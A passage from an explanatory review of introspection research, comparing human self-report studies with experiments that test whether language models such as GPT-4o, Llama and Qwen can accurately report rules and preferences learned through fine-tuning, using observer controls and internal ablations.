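| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups probably relied on shared ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent, and those ideas happened to be right. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The likeability reports agreed closely with the observers' guesses but were wrong, which shows that consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Each correlation is based on only five facts, however, so the individual figures are imprecise.

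Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that earlier studies of choice assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes of each option, whereas many people take shortcuts. In their own studies, only 40% of participants fitted that assumption. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting several models of choice to each person's decisions.

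The reported and fitted weights correlated at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately, but their average correlations were lower, at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants therefore seem to have had information that their choices alone didn't reveal.

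The two sets of findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that people might report more accurately if alerted in this way. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants.

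Describing yourself more accurately than observers do doesn't prove that you are introspecting. Someone from Manhattan may believe that Manhattanites will give up space for a better location, and assume the same of themselves. Morris and colleagues tested for this by checking whether observers were more accurate when they were demographically similar to the person they described, and found that they were not. But *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* acknowledges that inference is difficult to rule out completely.

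### Controls for models

A second model can serve as the observer if it sees everything in the first model's context, including any labels the first model has already given. The comparison is most useful when the examples fit two rules. The experimenter can use lists with "card" in a later position to find out which rule the first model follows, then ask both models to name that rule without showing them those lists. If the first model follows each rule half the time, and nothing in the prompt indicates which, the second model will be right about 50% of the time. If the first model is right 80% of the time, it must be drawing on something other than the prompt.

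The observer can also be much simpler than a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model had learned a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but was given a prompt that contradicted it. Another team had calculated the strength of each competing belief from the model's internal activity, and found that models could learn to predict which of three levels each score fell into. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers were 50% to 57% accurate, compared with 42% to 54% for the language models.

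After fine-tuning a model, the experimenter can leave the examples out of the prompt, so the model cannot reread them to infer the rule. The experimenter must still collect labels and stated rules in separate contexts, or the model could infer the rule from its own recent labels.

Arbitrary rules make a better test because a model can't guess a preference that the experimenter drew at random, whereas it can guess, even without examples, that a home buyer prefers more space. For word lists, "contains a certain word" is an obvious kind of rule, but the choice of "card" from a thousand possible words is arbitrary, so naming the right word is much stronger evidence than naming the right kind of rule.

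### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models have privileged access. They fine-tuned models to predict simple properties of their own answers. For example, a model saw an unfinished sentence and had to give the second character of the continuation it would write, without first writing the continuation or any reasoning. They then trained a second model, the observer, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of task.

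Llama 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Since each model was better at predicting itself, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

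The researchers also changed how GPT-4o answered by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. Its self-predictions had therefore changed, at least partly, along with its behaviour.

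The models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour disappeared on some tasks. They couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to a user's doubts or hints, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was 76.5% accurate.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, by internally computing the answer they would give and then extracting the property they were asked about. This would explain the failures on long outputs, which a model can't compute in one step. It also limits what the experiment shows about stated rules, because a model could predict its label for "felt card continent" by starting to label the list internally and still be unable to state the rule it follows. To get a rule this way, it would have to simulate many labels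 and generalise from them, which is again inference, although from evidence an outsider lacks.

### Reporting random preferences

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a test of stated rules, because the models had to report what drove a whole set of decisions. It also combined two of the controls: the preferences were arbitrary, and the prompts that asked the models to report them contained no examples.

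The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. Each option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer a low ceiling as a high one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The training data did not include the weights.

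After training, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. The learned weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate contexts, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and these reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. When the models without fine-tuning answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can explain little of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

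A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variance in the learned weights, which is far from complete self-knowledge. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had never learned, also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second improvement is harder to interpret because the models had to use common sense to choose for the new characters, and common sense could also have produced accurate reports.

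A further test could compare the reports with both the weights the models learned and the weights the researchers intended to teach, to see which they reflect. A second model could infer the intended weights from the same training data, but it would not necessarily share the first model's mistakes. If GPT-4o's reports followed only the intended weights, their correlation with those weights should be about 0.64 (0.54/0.84). If the reports followed only the learned weights, their correlation with the intended weights should be about 0.45 (0.54 × 0.84). The test would need precise estimates of the learned weights, because random error in those estimates would look like a mistake by the model.

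### Access to a rule and monitoring of a process

Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they distinguish privileged access from *monitoring*. A report shows monitoring only if the model also represents its own processing as such and the report comes from that representation. Like Plunkett and colleagues, they object that fine-tuning may have taught the models a separate fact about each character, such as that Macbeth likes low ceilings. A model could retrieve this fact as it would any other, without examining how it makes Macbeth's choices.

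Self-simulation falls short of monitoring for a different reason. The model computes an answer and then extracts a property from it, as it might from any other information. Singh and colleagues compare a model that monitors itself to a program that can obtain a description of its own variables, whereas an ordinary program only uses them. They also describe a simple mechanism that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity exceeds a threshold. The mechanism's reports could be accurate even though it represents nothing about its own processing.

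One study tested this concern on models' reports of injected thoughts. In some trials, the researchers injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection in trials with neither an injection nor such a prompt. It reported one in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of those with only the prompt. When Llama 3.1 70B could choose between the two explanations, under one wording it attributed real injections to an injection 40.2% of the time and to the prompt 37.6% of the time. These reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

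Monitoring is a stricter requirement than faithfulness. If a model has stored the fact that its rule is "contains 'card'", and it uses that rule, its report is accurate. But if developers later train the model to look for "lamp" instead and the stored fact doesn't change, the model will keep reporting "card" under every prompt. An experimenter can test for this by changing the labels through further training and then asking for the rule, much as Binder and colleagues did with predictions. Even then, a correct report wouldn't show that it comes from the process that produces the labels, because the new training might also have created a new stored fact.

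### Evidence from inside the model

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* calls a report *grounded* if the process it describes also causes the report. To look for grounding, the study repeated the experiment with random preferences on open-weight models, whose internals researchers can inspect. It compared two versions of Qwen3-32B saved at different points in the same training run. Both chose well, but only the later one reported its preferences accurately.

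The training left the original model unchanged and added a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to each of its 64 layers. The researchers could then *ablate* layers by removing their adapters. They removed the adapter from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on, and then did the same starting from the last layer. At each step they measured how closely the choices and reports still followed the intended preferences. From these measurements, they found that the preferences took effect in earlier layers in the later checkpoint.

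Qwen3-14B gave better reports after the researchers trained only its early layers. To test whether this was because it had fewer new weights, they also trained only the late layers. The reports were then either unrelated to the model's choices or negatively correlated with them, so the improvement depended on where the new weights were, not just on how many there were.

The researchers also tested whether choices and reports depend on the same weights. They had made each of their 32 pairs of models by adding a second, smaller adapter to both checkpoints. They ranked the parts of this adapter by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked parts, and measured how much of the adapter's effect returned on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is stronger evidence than two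 similar patterns of importance, because the researchers changed the model and observed the result.

However, all the accurate reporters came from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier one, so other changes between the checkpoints could explain some of the difference between the groups. Comparing characters within the earlier checkpoint avoids this problem, since the model reported some characters' preferences much better than others at that stage. Within that checkpoint, the correlation between accuracy and the overlap in weights was only 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

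The pattern also varied with the model and how the researchers tested it. In Gemma 4 31B, accurate reports either developed along with good choices or never appeared, without the long delay seen in Qwen. When Qwen3-32B could reason in writing before answering, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. It may have used the reasoning to imagine choices and infer the preferences from them. If so, letting a model reason before it states its rule could produce a more accurate answer but weaker evidence that the model has direct access to the rule.

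Unlike these experiments, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary study of a small Llama model, used free-form rules such as "blue or a circle", with labelled examples in the prompt. It examined whether one internal representation of the rule produced both the label and the stated rule, or whether the model inferred a second rule when asked to state one.

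The researchers copied internal activity between a normal run and one with example labels altered so that the model gave the opposite answer. For the two rules they tested, this could change the model's label but never changed its stated rule. They concluded that the model probably had two separate representations. But for the rule "not a circle", the activity that changed the label was mostly in early layers, at the words describing the new object. The intervention may therefore have changed how the model processed the object without changing its rule.

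Another of the study's tests switched the model's label for a new object from True to False, or the reverse, before asking for the rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time, as one would expect if the model was treating its own label as one more example and inferring a rule to fit. The model was too small to label and explain reliably in the same reply, so larger models may behave differently.

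### Adding varied prompts

Plunkett and colleagues asked for each character's weights ten times, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* asked 24 times. Both used the same wording with different pairs of options and averaged the answers. An experimenter could turn either design into a consistency test by using several wordings with the same pairs of options and keeping the answers separate.

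The two Qwen checkpoints would be especially useful for estimating how often faithful and unfaithful reporters agree with themselves, which the Bayesian calculation requires. An experimenter could count two reports as agreeing if they give the largest weight to the same attribute. If the earlier checkpoint's reports agreed almost as often as the later one's, agreement would be weak evidence of faithfulness.

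The same design could work for free-form rules. Researchers could train a model to label word lists for 100 characters, each with a randomly chosen rule, and then ask it to state a character's rule in a prompt without any lists. Suppose Macbeth's rule is "contains 'card'" and Thor's is "contains 'lamp'". Researchers could find the internal activity that carries Macbeth's rule during labelling and replace it with the activity that carries Thor's, both during labelling and while the model answers each elicitation prompt.

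| Macbeth's labels after the change | Macbeth's stated rule after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow "lamp" | "Lamp" under every prompt | The labels and all the articulations depend on the same internal information |
| Follow "lamp" | "Card" under every prompt | The articulations come from a separate stored fact |
| Follow "lamp" | "Lamp" under some prompts, "card" under others | Only some wordings draw on the information behind the labels |
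| Follow "card" | "Lamp" under every prompt | The change affected a stored description but not the labelling |

Before the change, the model might have answered "card" under every prompt in all four cases, so agreement between its answers would not have been enough to distinguish the cases.

The replacement must affect the rule without making the model treat Macbeth as Thor. If it swapped the characters' identities, the labels would follow "lamp", and so would a separately stored fact about the rule, making the two appear to share a source. To check for this, the researchers could make the same replacement and ask who wrote the play *Macbeth* is named after, or another question about the character unrelated to word lists. Those answers should stay the same.
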